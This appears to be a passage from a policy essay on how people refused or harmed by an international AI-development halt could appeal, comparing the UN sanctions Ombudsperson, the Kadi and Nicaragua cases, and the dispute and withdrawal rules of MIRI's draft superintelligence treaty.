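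The standard of review is the question the forum asks about the decision. If it asks only whether the halting actor followed its own rules, the medical researchers would lose at once, because their model needs more computing power than the rules allow. If it asks whether a reasonable official could have refused them, they would probably lose again. The forum would decide the case on the facts about the model and the patients only if it could ask whether the refusal was right.

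A short deadline for appealing can shut people out, and without a deadline for deciding, they can wait for years. The remedy may be an order to grant the permit, an order to decide again, compensation or only advice. The rules may also let the decider overrule the result, and can make that easy or hard.

Ombudsmen, tribunals and courts usually differ on these points as follows, though countries vary.

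| | Ombudsman | Tribunal | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | One official, often chosen by a parliament for a fixed term | Judges and specialists, usually on fixed terms | Judges who often serve until retirement |
| Evidence | Investigates personally, with files and interviews | Parties supply it, and the tribunal can often order more | Parties supply it under stricter rules |
| Question asked | Was the person treated fairly? | Was the decision right? | Was the decision lawful? |
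| Time | Months | Months | Often years, with appeals |
| Remedy | A recommendation | A binding decision, often in place of the old one | A binding order, often to decide again |
| Can the decider overrule it? | Yes, by declining to follow it | Only by appealing or changing the law | Only by appealing or changing the law |

An ombudsman suits people without money, because the ombudsman does the investigating. A specialist tribunal would probably suit the medical researchers best, since its members could understand the model and grant the permit themselves. But a very powerful body may refuse to accept a tribunal above it. The United Nations Security Council refused for years, then accepted something between an ombudsman and a tribunal.

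### The early lists

The Security Council is in some ways like an actor that has stopped all rival AI development. Its decisions on peace and security bind every member state, no court has general power to strike them down, and many of its decisions about individuals rest on intelligence that governments will not publish.

In October 1999, through resolution 1267, the Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden. It later extended them to bin Laden and Al-Qaida, and the list of names grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001. A committee of all fifteen Council members decides who is listed. Every state must then freeze the person's money and stop them from crossing its borders. The Council calls these measures preventive, so they don't require a conviction, and a listing has no fixed end.

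At first a listed person had no independent body to appeal to. He could ask his own government to raise the case, and if it agreed, all fifteen committee members had to consent before his name was removed. Even a willing government might fail. Belgium gave the committee the names of a couple, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, while it was investigating them. A Belgian court later ordered the government to seek their removal, and the investigation ended without a trial, but they stayed on the list until 2009.

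According to *Sanctions* (2024), by the nonprofit Security Council Report, concern about such procedures had already grown in the 1990s, as the Council created more sanctions regimes with inconsistent and opaque ways of adding and removing names.

### The Focal Point and the Ombudsperson

In December 2006 the Council created the Focal Point for Delisting, an office in the UN Secretariat to which listed people could write directly. The office forwarded each request to the government that had proposed the name and to the person's own government. If those governments did not comment and no committee member took up the case within a further month, the request counted as rejected, so a person could lose without anyone giving a reason or even an opinion. The Focal Point did not investigate or recommend anything, so it did little more than receive complaints and pass them on. The United Nations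 (2024) records several people who came off lists at a member state's request while their own requests were pending.

The Council went further for the Al-Qaida list on 17 December 2009, when it created the Office of the Ombudsperson. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, took office in 2010. She could question governments, talk to the petitioner and set out the main arguments for the committee. The committee still needed the consent of all its members to remove a name, so a single government could block a removal.

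In June 2011, through resolution 1989, the Council reversed that rule. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name, it stays on the list. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing it, the sanctions end sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. Any one member can still refer the decision to the full Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes, and the sanctions continue in the meantime.

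Before 2011 a government could keep a name on the list just by withholding its consent, but now it must persuade the fourteen other committee members or force an awkward debate in the Council. Under the current rule, a man named Lionel Dumont came off the list on 21 February 2025, exactly sixty days after the Ombudsperson presented his report on the case to the committee. In another case, the committee refused removal on the day it heard the report.

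The United Nations says on its page about the office that the committee may overturn a recommendation but had never done so when the page was written. The committee may respect the Ombudsperson's judgement or find overturning it too much trouble, or Ombudspersons may avoid recommendations that would provoke a fight. In *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024), Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then the Ombudsperson, felt it necessary to write that governments should not try to "influence or coax" him.

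Malanjum asked whether there was now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. He did not review the committee's original decision or make assumptions about what information it had. National court judgments did not bind him, since a court may have asked a different question under a different standard. This approach helps petitioners because the listing governments have to answer the petitioner's arguments and may have only an old summary to rely on. It also means that someone the committee listed by mistake can come off the list without anyone finding that it was a mistake, and the procedure offers no compensation.

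### Petitions, delistings and refusals

The office had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025, according to Malanjum's *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil* (2025). The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. The granted petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. The committee had removed four more people before the Ombudsperson finished with their cases. One more delisting through the office followed in June 2025, according to a UN notice in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

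About two thirds of petitioners who completed the procedure therefore won, so it does more than collect complaints. Petitioners have become less likely to win over time, though. In July 2013 the United Nations (2013) counted two refusals among 34 completed cases. By December 2021 the committee had granted 65 requests and refused 23 (United Nations, 2021). Subtracting those totals from the 2025 figures leaves seven successes and ten refusals in just over three years.

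A likely explanation is that many early petitioners were added to the list on thin evidence in the rush after September 2001, and that the remaining listings are better supported. The Ombudspersons may also have become more cautious, and the totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Petitions are also few, at fewer than eight a year. Malanjum thinks many listed people do not know that the office exists, particularly in parts of Asia, so not petitioning is poor evidence that they accept their listing.

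### How independent the Ombudsperson is

The UN Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson after consulting the committee, and the Council tells the Ombudsperson to take no instructions from any government. The terms of the job protect that independence less well. The Council renews the office for a limited time, most recently until 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2024). Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on budget approval. In 2024 he reported that his office still lacked full autonomy and that he worried about the independence of its staff whenever the post was vacant. In March 2025 he resigned, effective that October.

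The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, sets stricter standards for ombudsmen. Its 2019 principles recommend an adequate and independent budget and a term longer than that of whoever appoints the ombudsman, preferably a single term of at least seven years. Ombudsmen elsewhere also face growing pressures, which a panel that included a member of the commission discussed at a UN meeting (summarised in United Nations, 2026).

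A lack of money can weaken an appeal process even when its rules stay the same. During a UN cash crisis, Malanjum had to cancel a trip to interview a petitioner and a character witness, and the committee gave him two more months. Translations also took longer, which delayed his decisions to accept cases and the committee's decisions on his reports. He considers in-person interviews essential for judging whether a petitioner is telling the truth, and some governments share sensitive information only face to face. A forum that reviews a halting actor would need a budget that the actor does not control. Otherwise, the actor could slow appeals by withholding money for travel.

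### People on the other lists

The Ombudsperson serves only people on the list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State (ISIL). People on the UN's other sanctions lists had to use the Focal Point set up in 2006, though the consequences for them could be much the same. In July 2024 the Council unanimously strengthened the Focal Point for every committee except the one the Ombudsperson serves (United Nations, 2024). Malta, which drafted the change with the United States, explained that a new Focal Point would talk to petitioners, gather information widely and give the committees a comprehensive report. The committees would then deliberate and decide (United Nations, 2024).

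The new Focal Point would investigate much as the Ombudsperson does, but removing a name from the list would still need the committee's agreement. According to the UN's delisting page, the new procedures could not start until the Secretary-General had appointed someone to run them. The UN also reported that a budget committee was told the Focal Point would need the same independence and resources as the Ombudsperson. Even with equal resources, the Focal Point would have less power.

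Some governments dislike even the stronger model. The United Nations reported that when the Council renewed the Ombudsperson's mandate in June 2024, Algeria's delegate stressed that member states should drive both listing and delisting. A coalition of governments that had halted rival AI development would probably hear the same argument from its members. Its appeal procedure might also exclude some decisions that do just as much harm as the ones it covers.

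### The Kadi judgments

The UN Security Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its Al-Qaida list on 17 October 2001. Two days later the European Community added his name to its own regulation, which froze his assets in every member state. Kadi denied any part in terrorism, and nobody had shown him evidence. He could not sue the Security Council, so he asked the European courts to annul the regulation.

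Kadi lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it could not review measures that merely carried out the Council's orders, except against a few rules that bind even the Council. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It held that it was judging the European regulation and not the UN resolution, and that European measures must respect fundamental rights whatever their origin. Kadi could not defend himself because nobody had told him why he was listed. The court also considered the Focal Point and found that the procedure was still essentially diplomatic. It annulled the regulation for Kadi but left it in force for three months to give officials time to correct their procedure.

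The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, read his reply and listed him again. In September 2010 the lower court, by then renamed the General Court, annulled that listing too. It found that the Commission had heard him only as a formality and had not intended to question the UN committee's findings. In the court's view, the new Ombudsperson did not solve the problem, because a single committee member could still block a removal.

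The Commission, the Council representing the EU's member governments, and Britain appealed. By the time the Court of Justice ruled on 18 July 2013, the UN had already removed Kadi from its list through the Ombudsperson process, after eleven years. The court rejected the appeals anyway. It held that European authorities must be able to show solid enough evidence for at least one of the reasons they rely on. Most of the reasons against Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence to support them.

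### How far the judgments caused the reform

The timing suggests that the judgments mattered a great deal. The Council created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the 2008 ruling, and it removed the single-member veto nine months after the General Court had criticized it as a defect. In the resolution that created the office, the Council acknowledged that the sanctions faced legal and other challenges. The UN Charter obliged European governments to enforce listings that their own courts might annul, and financial sanctions work badly if European banks cannot apply them.

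Pressure for reform also came from elsewhere. Heads of government had called for fair and clear listing procedures at the UN's 2005 summit, and the UN set up the Focal Point almost two years before Kadi's first victory. A group of states that included Switzerland and Sweden had been pressing for independent review. In 2009 a Canadian federal judge also condemned the UN procedure in the case of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian on the list. The case for review had therefore already been made when the Kadi judgments made the reformers harder to ignore. The judgments probably explain the speed of the reform and the 2011 change in the voting rule better than they explain the idea of review.

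The strongest protection went to the list that had provoked the most damaging lawsuits, which supports this reading. Politics may also be a reason, since the other lists often include officials and allies of governments that the Council's members may be keener to protect or punish.

Asked at a press conference whether the strengthened office would satisfy European courts, Prost would not predict what they would decide, according to a United Nations account. She said that many early criticisms had proved wrong in practice and that she meant to use her powers as aggressively as she could. In 2013 the Court of Justice still found that the UN procedure did not provide effective judicial protection. The Council did not create a court in response, so the judgment changed the UN system much less than the earlier rulings had.

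### Evidence that the challenger cannot see

Secret evidence causes trouble in all these procedures. A listed person may be able to refute a claim that he met a certain courier in a certain city, but only if he knows about it. The government that made the claim may fear that disclosing the details would expose an informant.

The Ombudsperson deals with this by asking governments for permission to read classified material. By March 2025 the office had made 22 standing arrangements with governments and one for a single occasion. Each arrangement settles in advance what the Ombudsperson may see and how much of it may go into the report. Since 2024 petitioners have received a redacted copy of the whole report instead of only a summary. Malanjum considers this a real improvement because petitioners can now read nearly all of the report, including the reasons for the recommendation.

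The Ombudsperson cannot compel governments to share information. In the two cases that finished between April and September 2024, seven governments did not reply. A petitioner also has no representative who sees the secret material, so the Ombudsperson must act as both investigator and judge, and think of the objections the petitioner would have raised.

In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had given a Sikh activist, Karamjit Singh Chahal, no proper way to challenge his deportation on security grounds. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating a special commission that can hear secret evidence in the absence of the person concerned. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, argues for that person when the secret evidence is heard. The advocate can talk freely with the person before seeing the secret material, but afterwards generally needs permission to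 communicate about the case. An advocate who learns of an alleged meeting may therefore be unable to ask the person where they were that day.

In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case that foreign terrorism suspects had brought against Britain. It held that people in such hearings must learn at least enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. The government may withhold its sources, but it cannot win mainly on secret evidence if it has given the person only general assertions.

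Some of the strongest critics of closed hearings are the special advocates. When the British government proposed in 2011 to use them in ordinary civil cases, many advocates told the government that such hearings were inherently unfair. Lord Kerr, a Supreme Court judge, explained why in a judgment that year: "Evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead." A judge who hears only one side can easily find it convincing. Defenders reply that the alternatives are often worse, because a court that cannot look at secret evidence must either exclude it, which may make a fair trial impossible, or trust the government. Parliament accepted that argument and extended closed hearings to civil cases in 2013.

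The Court of Justice took a useful further step in the 2013 Kadi judgment, which requires judges to see the secret material themselves and decide whether there is a good reason to withhold it. If there is no good reason and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, the court decides the case without it. If there is a good reason, the judges consider whether a summary would be enough and take into account that the person could not answer the rest. An authority that keeps too much secret can therefore weaken its own case.

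### When the reasons would help others build dangerous AI

A halting actor would have the usual secrets about informants and surveillance. More awkwardly, its reasons for refusing a project could themselves be dangerous technical information. Suppose it refused the medical researchers because their training method, applied to different data, would produce a system that could improve itself. Telling them so would give that information to people unusually good at using it. A suspected terrorist, by contrast, learns nothing about explosives from hearing that someone saw him at an airport.

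The claim could be true, but it would also be convenient for a halting actor, which could make it about nearly every refusal. Only people with rare expertise could tell when it was false. A special advocate with only legal training would need an independent technical adviser to assess it, and that adviser would be one more person who knew the secret. The halting actor would therefore want as few advisers as possible, preferably chosen from its own former staff. Both sides would have reasonable arguments about the number of advisers, so the rules should fix it before any case arises.

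The Kadi approach needs adjusting too. When a court disregards undisclosed evidence in a sanctions case, the worst result is usually that one person regains access to his money. Disregarding a true warning about a training method might let someone build what the halt exists to prevent. A forum could reasonably let the halting actor keep such information secret if the forum's judges and technical advisers had examined it and agreed that it was dangerous. The actor should still lose if it refused to show the forum anything. Otherwise it could win any case by saying that its reasons were too dangerous to disclose.

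The halting actor could often tell the researchers which feature of their plan caused the refusal without explaining how that feature becomes dangerous. It might object to the size of the training run, the general scientific text in the data, or the plan to publish the finished model. The researchers could then change that feature or dispute the objection.

### The researchers' appeal, step by step

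Suppose a treaty agency has refused the cancer researchers, and its members have created an appeals office modelled on the UN Ombudsperson. The researchers first need a written refusal that identifies the rule they broke and the feature that worried the agency. They already know about the refusal because they applied, whereas some people on the UN list may not know that they can petition. They then fill in a simple request. UN petitioners do not need a lawyer, and 48 of the 112 managed without one.

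The appeals office then asks the agency for its file. The UN Ombudsperson may have to write to many governments and wait for each to reply. Here one agency holds most of the evidence, so the work should go faster, but a refusal to cooperate would do more damage. A sensible rule would give the agency a month to respond and then let the office decide on the researchers' evidence alone, unless the agency had shown why it needed longer.

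The dialogue phase of Malanjum's procedure comes next. The researchers explain that their model will read tissue images and answer one kind of question. In a closed session, the agency's engineers tell the reviewer, the special advocate and the independent adviser that they object to the general scientific text in the training data, because they fear that a large model trained on it would also learn to do AI research. The reviewer tells the researchers about the objection but not about the experiments behind it. The researchers reply that they can drop the text and train only on images and diagnoses, though this would make the model somewhat less accurate.

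That exchange might settle the dispute by agreement. If the agency still refuses, the reviewer has to choose a standard for judging the refusal. The UN standard, whether a reasonable and credible basis exists, would favour the agency, because there is some basis for worry about almost any large model. A better test would be whether the refusal reduces the danger enough to justify the harm to patients, given the changes the researchers have offered. The reviewer might then recommend a permit on the condition that the training runs on the agency's own computers and the finished model stays there.

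The recommendation would take effect after a fixed period unless the agency's member governments all voted to reject it. This rule works at the UN because fifteen governments that distrust one another seldom all agree on a contentious question. It would protect the researchers much less if the members were two great powers that had already agreed on the refusal. The rule would be worthless at a company, because the board that had approved the refusal could vote unanimously to keep it. A company's appeals office would need an outside body, such as a court or a group of governments, to decide whether the company could overrule a recommendation.

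An appeal would take about fourteen months at the UN's pace. The Ombudsperson received the case of Yassine Chekkouri on 23 June 2023 and spent six months gathering information and four in dialogue. The committee heard the report two months later, and Chekkouri came off the list on 23 August 2024. Patients with aggressive cancers could die during a delay that long, though it may be tolerable for someone who has already spent years on a list. A technical appeals office with one file to read could set a limit of perhaps three months, with a week or two for the members to object. The office might still miss its deadlines if the agency controlled its budget.

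Researchers who apply later would want to read the reasons for earlier decisions. The UN keeps the Ombudsperson's full reports confidential, and only the permanent members of the Council reliably have access to old ones. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on people who had come off the list, though he feared that governments would then share less information. For AI permits, publishing the reasons would be worth some of that risk, because hospitals could design their models to pass and the reviewer would have to treat similar cases alike. If several teams won the same exemption, the appeals office could recommend changing the limit.

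## Review by other states and by international courts

An appeals office might settle the cancer researchers' dispute, but the state that lost its data centre has a quarrel with other states, and an ombudsman cannot order soldiers to leave. Governments have three established ways of reviewing what other governments do.

In political review, government representatives discuss a complaint and vote on it. The UN Security Council works this way, as does the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Delegates vote as their governments instruct, so the outcome would depend on how many governments would tolerate the seizure. In judicial review, independent judges decide whether the seizure was lawful and publish their reasons. In technical review, inspectors enter the building, examine the chips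 and records, and report whether engineers were training a forbidden system.

Inspectors are most needed in the data centre case, because the two sides disagree about a fact. But inspectors can only report what they find. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. He was right about both, but the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

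Governments can also get rid of inspectors they dislike. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who ran the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The body's member states dismissed him in the middle of his term by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani appealed to a tribunal in Geneva that hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In 2003, after he had been replaced, the tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful, because officials whom governments can remove at will are not independent, and awarded him damages.

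### Nobody should judge their own cause

By the fourth century, Roman emperors had forbidden people to judge their own cases, and English judges later adopted the same principle. In 1606 the London College of Physicians, which kept half of such fines, fined Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence. It later jailed him. Edward Coke, ruling for Bonham in 1610, objected that the college's officers could not be judges, enforcers and parties in the same case.

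The principle has also reached disputes between states. Britain and Turkey disagreed about the border between Turkey and Iraq, which Britain then controlled, and in 1924 the question went to the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. Britain had a permanent seat on that Council, which decided by unanimity, so it could have blocked any border it disliked. In 1925 the League asked the world court of the time what to do. The judges replied that the two parties could vote, but that nobody should count their votes when working out whether the Council was unanimous. (The Council then gave most of the disputed province to Iraq anyway, as Britain had wanted.)

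The UN Charter contains a weaker rule. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but may vote on sanctions and the use of force. Council members have rarely followed even this rule.

### The Executive Council in MIRI's draft

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example for governments to negotiate over, not as a finished treaty.

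Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council starts with the United States and China and may admit others. It sets policy, appoints and can recall the technical body's director-general, and adopts the budget, which only Council members pay for. It can act only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body. In an emergency, the director-general may tighten some limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

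Although the proposed agency would be created by treaty and is meant to include nearly every state, in practice it would work like a council of two great powers whose rules many other states had accepted. Pettit defended international bodies only if no country or group of countries dominated them, and this agency would fail that test from the start.

The other members would have little say over the rules. Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the agreement by consensus, and the amendment then takes effect for everyone. Other states may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but "is not obligated to adopt". They may also attend a review conference every three years. The Council can invite states to its sessions, where they may see sensitive information and join the debate but can't vote. A government could therefore become bound by terms that were not in the agreement it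 signed.

Article XII of the draft lets a member take "Protective Actions" without anyone's permission when it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort except in emergencies. The acting state may not annex territory or change a regime, and it must publish a statement explaining what it has attacked and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action.

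### When an ordinary member seizes the data centre

Suppose that an ordinary member, relying on its own spies, sends troops across the border and seizes a neighbour's data centre. The neighbour says that nobody there was training anything forbidden. Misuse of Protective Actions is one of the complaints that Article XI expressly covers, so the neighbour can use the following procedure:

1. It notifies the raiding state and sends copies of its complaint to the director-general and the Council.
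2. The raiding state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If the neighbour is still dissatisfied, it asks the Council to help adjudicate. The Council shares what information it thinks appropriate, and it may tell the technical body to collect documents or hold closed sessions with experts.
4. The Council decides whether the raiding state violated the agreement.

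The Council must also review every Protective Action under Article XII, so it should look at the raid even if the neighbour is too frightened to complain.

The United States and China would therefore decide the case. If neither had a stake in the two countries, they might judge it quite well. They would have most of the evidence, since the technical body must pass them everything it learns, and plenty of engineers who could understand it. But both must agree to any finding against the raiding state. If that state were an American ally, the United States could withhold its agreement, the Council would make no finding, and the seizure would stand. Before 2011, one government could likewise keep a person on the UN's Al-Qaida list by refusing its consent to their removal.

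The neighbour would have other problems even if the Council were friendly. The raiding state has five days to answer, but the Council has no deadline. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the limits on AI development without authorisation is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so the neighbour would have to show that its engineers had stayed within the limits. Showing that they had trained something harmless on too many chips would not be enough.

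Even if the neighbour won its case, it might not get the data centre back. If the Council finds a violation, it may order extra monitoring, make the guilty state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. These are only examples, so the Council could perhaps order the raiding state to return the data centre, but the paper does not mention return or compensation. The listed remedies would punish the raiding state without making up the neighbour's loss. A Protective Action must end once somebody has verified the surrender of the dangerous chips, but in this case the raid itself has achieved that, so the troops could go home with the chips.

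### When a Council member seizes it

Suppose the United States carried out the raid. The neighbour must send its complaint to the United States, with a copy to the Council, where the United States has one of the two votes. Five days later, the United States replies that the evidence is secret, and the neighbour asks the Council to adjudicate. Since the Council acts only by consensus, it can find that the United States broke the agreement only if the United States agrees. No rule requires a member to recuse itself when its own conduct is in question.

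MIRI's *Summary* of the draft suggests that the Council could be a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could play that role between two ordinary members, but a Council member that has sent in its own troops is not neutral.

The neighbour's best hope would be China. China would have all the information the technical body holds, and it could say publicly that the raid was unjustified. It could also refuse to approve budgets or inspections that the United States wanted until Washington backed down. This is probably more leverage than a small country has against the United States today. But China would use it when it suited China, and might drop the complaint in return for something else. The neighbour could not object.

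The League's 1925 solution of not counting the votes of the parties to a dispute does not help much here. China alone would decide whether American raids were justified, and the United States alone would judge Chinese raids. Each would have a strong motive to convict its rival, and neither would sign an agreement on those terms. The rule against judging one's own cause works well only when enough judges have no part in the dispute. A Council of two would have at most one such judge, and none if the two powers had planned the raid together.

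### Leaving the agreement

A government that loses a dispute in an ordinary international body can threaten to leave, and the other members may make concessions to keep it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. Either side could leave START on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same wording but requires only ninety days' notice.

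Scher and colleagues keep that wording in Article XV but make leaving much harder. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either hand over or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every chip cluster larger than a well-funded university's. The Council must approve whoever takes control of anything handed over. After leaving, the state can still face Protective Actions if anyone has credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say the duties in the notice period go beyond any precedent they readily found.

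The authors have a good reason for not letting a state that leaves the halt keep its data centres. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite sanctions. If states could leave with their chips, one departure might set off a race, and the authors believe a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Anyone who accepts that danger should probably accept the restriction.

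Members cannot pressure the Council by threatening to leave. A state that left would also lose its right to complain, because only parties to the agreement can use Article XI. If someone then attacked it by mistake, the Council would still have to review the attack, but the state would have no right to present its case. A state that never joined would be no better off, since non-members may not own large clusters of AI chips and are open to the same attacks.

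Council members would be in a stronger position than ordinary members, which would have to accept whatever arrangement the Council chose. The United States would still have its vote on the Council during its year of notice, so it could refuse to approve any arrangement for its own chips.

### The reasons for giving two states a veto

The paper gives several reasons for this design. The United States and China lead the world in AI, so no halt can work unless both join, and powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security. A small Council can also respond quickly when the technology changes. Because it decides by consensus, neither member can weaken the limits on its own under pressure from industry or voters. Neither would trust an international body to catch the other cheating, so each keeps its own intelligence effort, which also means giving up less independence.

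They argue that states will attack a rogue AI project whatever a treaty says, as Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think it is better to write down when such attacks are acceptable, which also warns anyone thinking of starting such a project. They chose deadlines of hours and days hoping that states would wait for a ruling before attacking, though they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its own safety.

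These are strong reasons for giving the two powers a veto over the limits themselves. I would not want a majority of small states to be able to raise the training threshold over the objections of the people watching for cheats, and neither would most supporters of a halt. Wait

ing for both powers to agree before anyone loosens a limit may cost the world some useful AI, but loosening it wrongly could be fatal.

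The same reasons do much less to justify a veto over whether a past raid was a mistake. By the time the Council reviews a raid, the chips have already been seized, and a finding of misuse would mainly embarrass the government responsible and require it to pay compensation. A treaty could keep the veto over the limits and have another body review raids. The best objection is that a government expecting a hostile verdict might hesitate to carry out a necessary raid. This is a real risk, but a government convinced that it was preventing human extinction would probably not be deterred by having to pay compensation.

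People in MIRI's circle have published a version with a much broader Council on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law. Many of its articles are nearly identical to those in the other version, but the voting rules are very different, as a comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention shows.

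| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | 41 elected states |
| Usual voting rule | Consensus | Majority | Two thirds on matters of substance |
| Surprise inspection of a suspected site | Every Council member must agree | A majority must agree | Goes ahead unless three quarters vote to stop it |
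| Amendments | Council alone, by consensus | Any member state can block them | Any member state can block them |
| Referral to judges | None | None | International Court of Justice, if both sides agree |

Under the website's rules, the United States would have one vote in fifteen on its own raid, and the Council would have to report its review to a conference where every member state has a vote. The cancer researchers might also do better, because their training run would count as approved if the agency did not respond to their government's report of it within thirty days, although the agency could extend that period. In the version by Scher and colleagues, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve such a run in writing.

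Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the state that requests a surprise inspection nor the state that would be inspected may vote on whether to stop it. The United States, China and Russia all accepted that rule, so great powers will sometimes agree not to vote in their own cases. But the rule has had little testing, because no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

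### Nicaragua against the United States

Scher and colleagues modelled their disputes procedure partly on that convention, and they note that it encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. They left that step out of their own draft. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the court's fifteen judges for nine-year terms, and no state has a veto in the election. The court can hear a case only if both states have consented, whether for that case alone, in a treaty or in a general declaration.

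In the early 1980s the United States was arming the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and it had secretly laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Both countries had made general declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. On 6 April 1984, after learning that Nicaragua was about to sue, the United States announced that its declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued three days later. The court held that the United States was bound by its promise to give six months' notice of any such change.

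On 10 May, a month after Nicaragua sued, the court ordered the United States to stop blocking Nicaraguan ports, especially by laying mines. All the judges, including the American, supported that part of the order. After the court decided in November that it could hear the whole case, the United States withdrew from the proceedings. The court continued without it, relying partly on public statements by American officials.

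In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to three that the United States could not justify its actions against Nicaragua as the defence of Nicaragua's neighbours, and that it owed Nicaragua reparations. The court rejected some of Nicaragua's claims, including that Washington was responsible for everything the contras did. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and paid nothing. A new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with Washington, dropped the case in 1991.

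The case shows that judges can examine a superpower's use of force and its claim of self-defence without the superpower's help, and fast enough to matter to the owner of a seized data centre. The law they would apply is less clear. The judges held that self-defence requires an armed attack, and expressly left open whether a state may respond to an attack that is merely imminent. Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement claims a right to strike before anyone has built a superintelligence, let alone used one. Judges hearing a case under the agreement could at least apply its own standards, such as credible evidence, necessity and proportion.

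In October 1985, while the case was still undecided, the United States gave six months' notice that it was ending its general consent to the court's jurisdiction. The People's Republic of China has never given general consent, and in 2016 it rejected a law-of-the-sea tribunal's ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. So neither of the two founding Council members could be sued over a raid unless the agreement contained their consent.

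### Libya and the Lockerbie bombing

Nicaragua sued a single powerful state, but Libya came closer to challenging a body like the halting actor, whose decisions bind everyone. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft allowed it to try them itself. In March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice to protect that right while the case continued.

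Three days after the judges finished hearing arguments, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. In April the judges refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. They reasoned that the UN Charter requires states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and that this duty overrides their rights under other treaties. Britain and the United States, Libya's accusers, had both voted for the resolution, so they had helped to change the law that applied to their own case while it was being decided.

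In 1998, however, the judges held that they could hear the case, because Libya had sued before the Council issued its order. They put off deciding what effect the order had. Later that year the United States and Britain accepted a compromise under which Scottish judges tried the two men in the Netherlands, convicting one and acquitting the other. The parties withdrew Libya's case in 2003, so the court never ruled on the order's effect.

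The ruling may have helped to bring about the compromise, but African governments had also announced that they would stop enforcing the sanctions, which was probably more urgent for Washington and London. Nobody knows whether the court would have been willing to overrule the Security Council. A Council that could amend its agreement by consensus, like the one in MIRI's proposed agreement, could change the rules after a state had complained, as the Security Council did to Libya. A treaty could prevent this with a short clause saying that amendments do not affect complaints already made.

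### How one member stopped the Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had the strongest court that great powers have accepted in modern times. When one member complained about another's trade barriers, a panel of experts ruled, and the ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject it. The losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms. Three of them heard each appeal. The United States, the European Union and China all won some cases there and lost others.

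The weak point of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was that appointments needed consensus. American governments of both parties complained that the body exceeded its powers, missed its deadlines and treated its past rulings as binding. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every new appointment. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear appeals.

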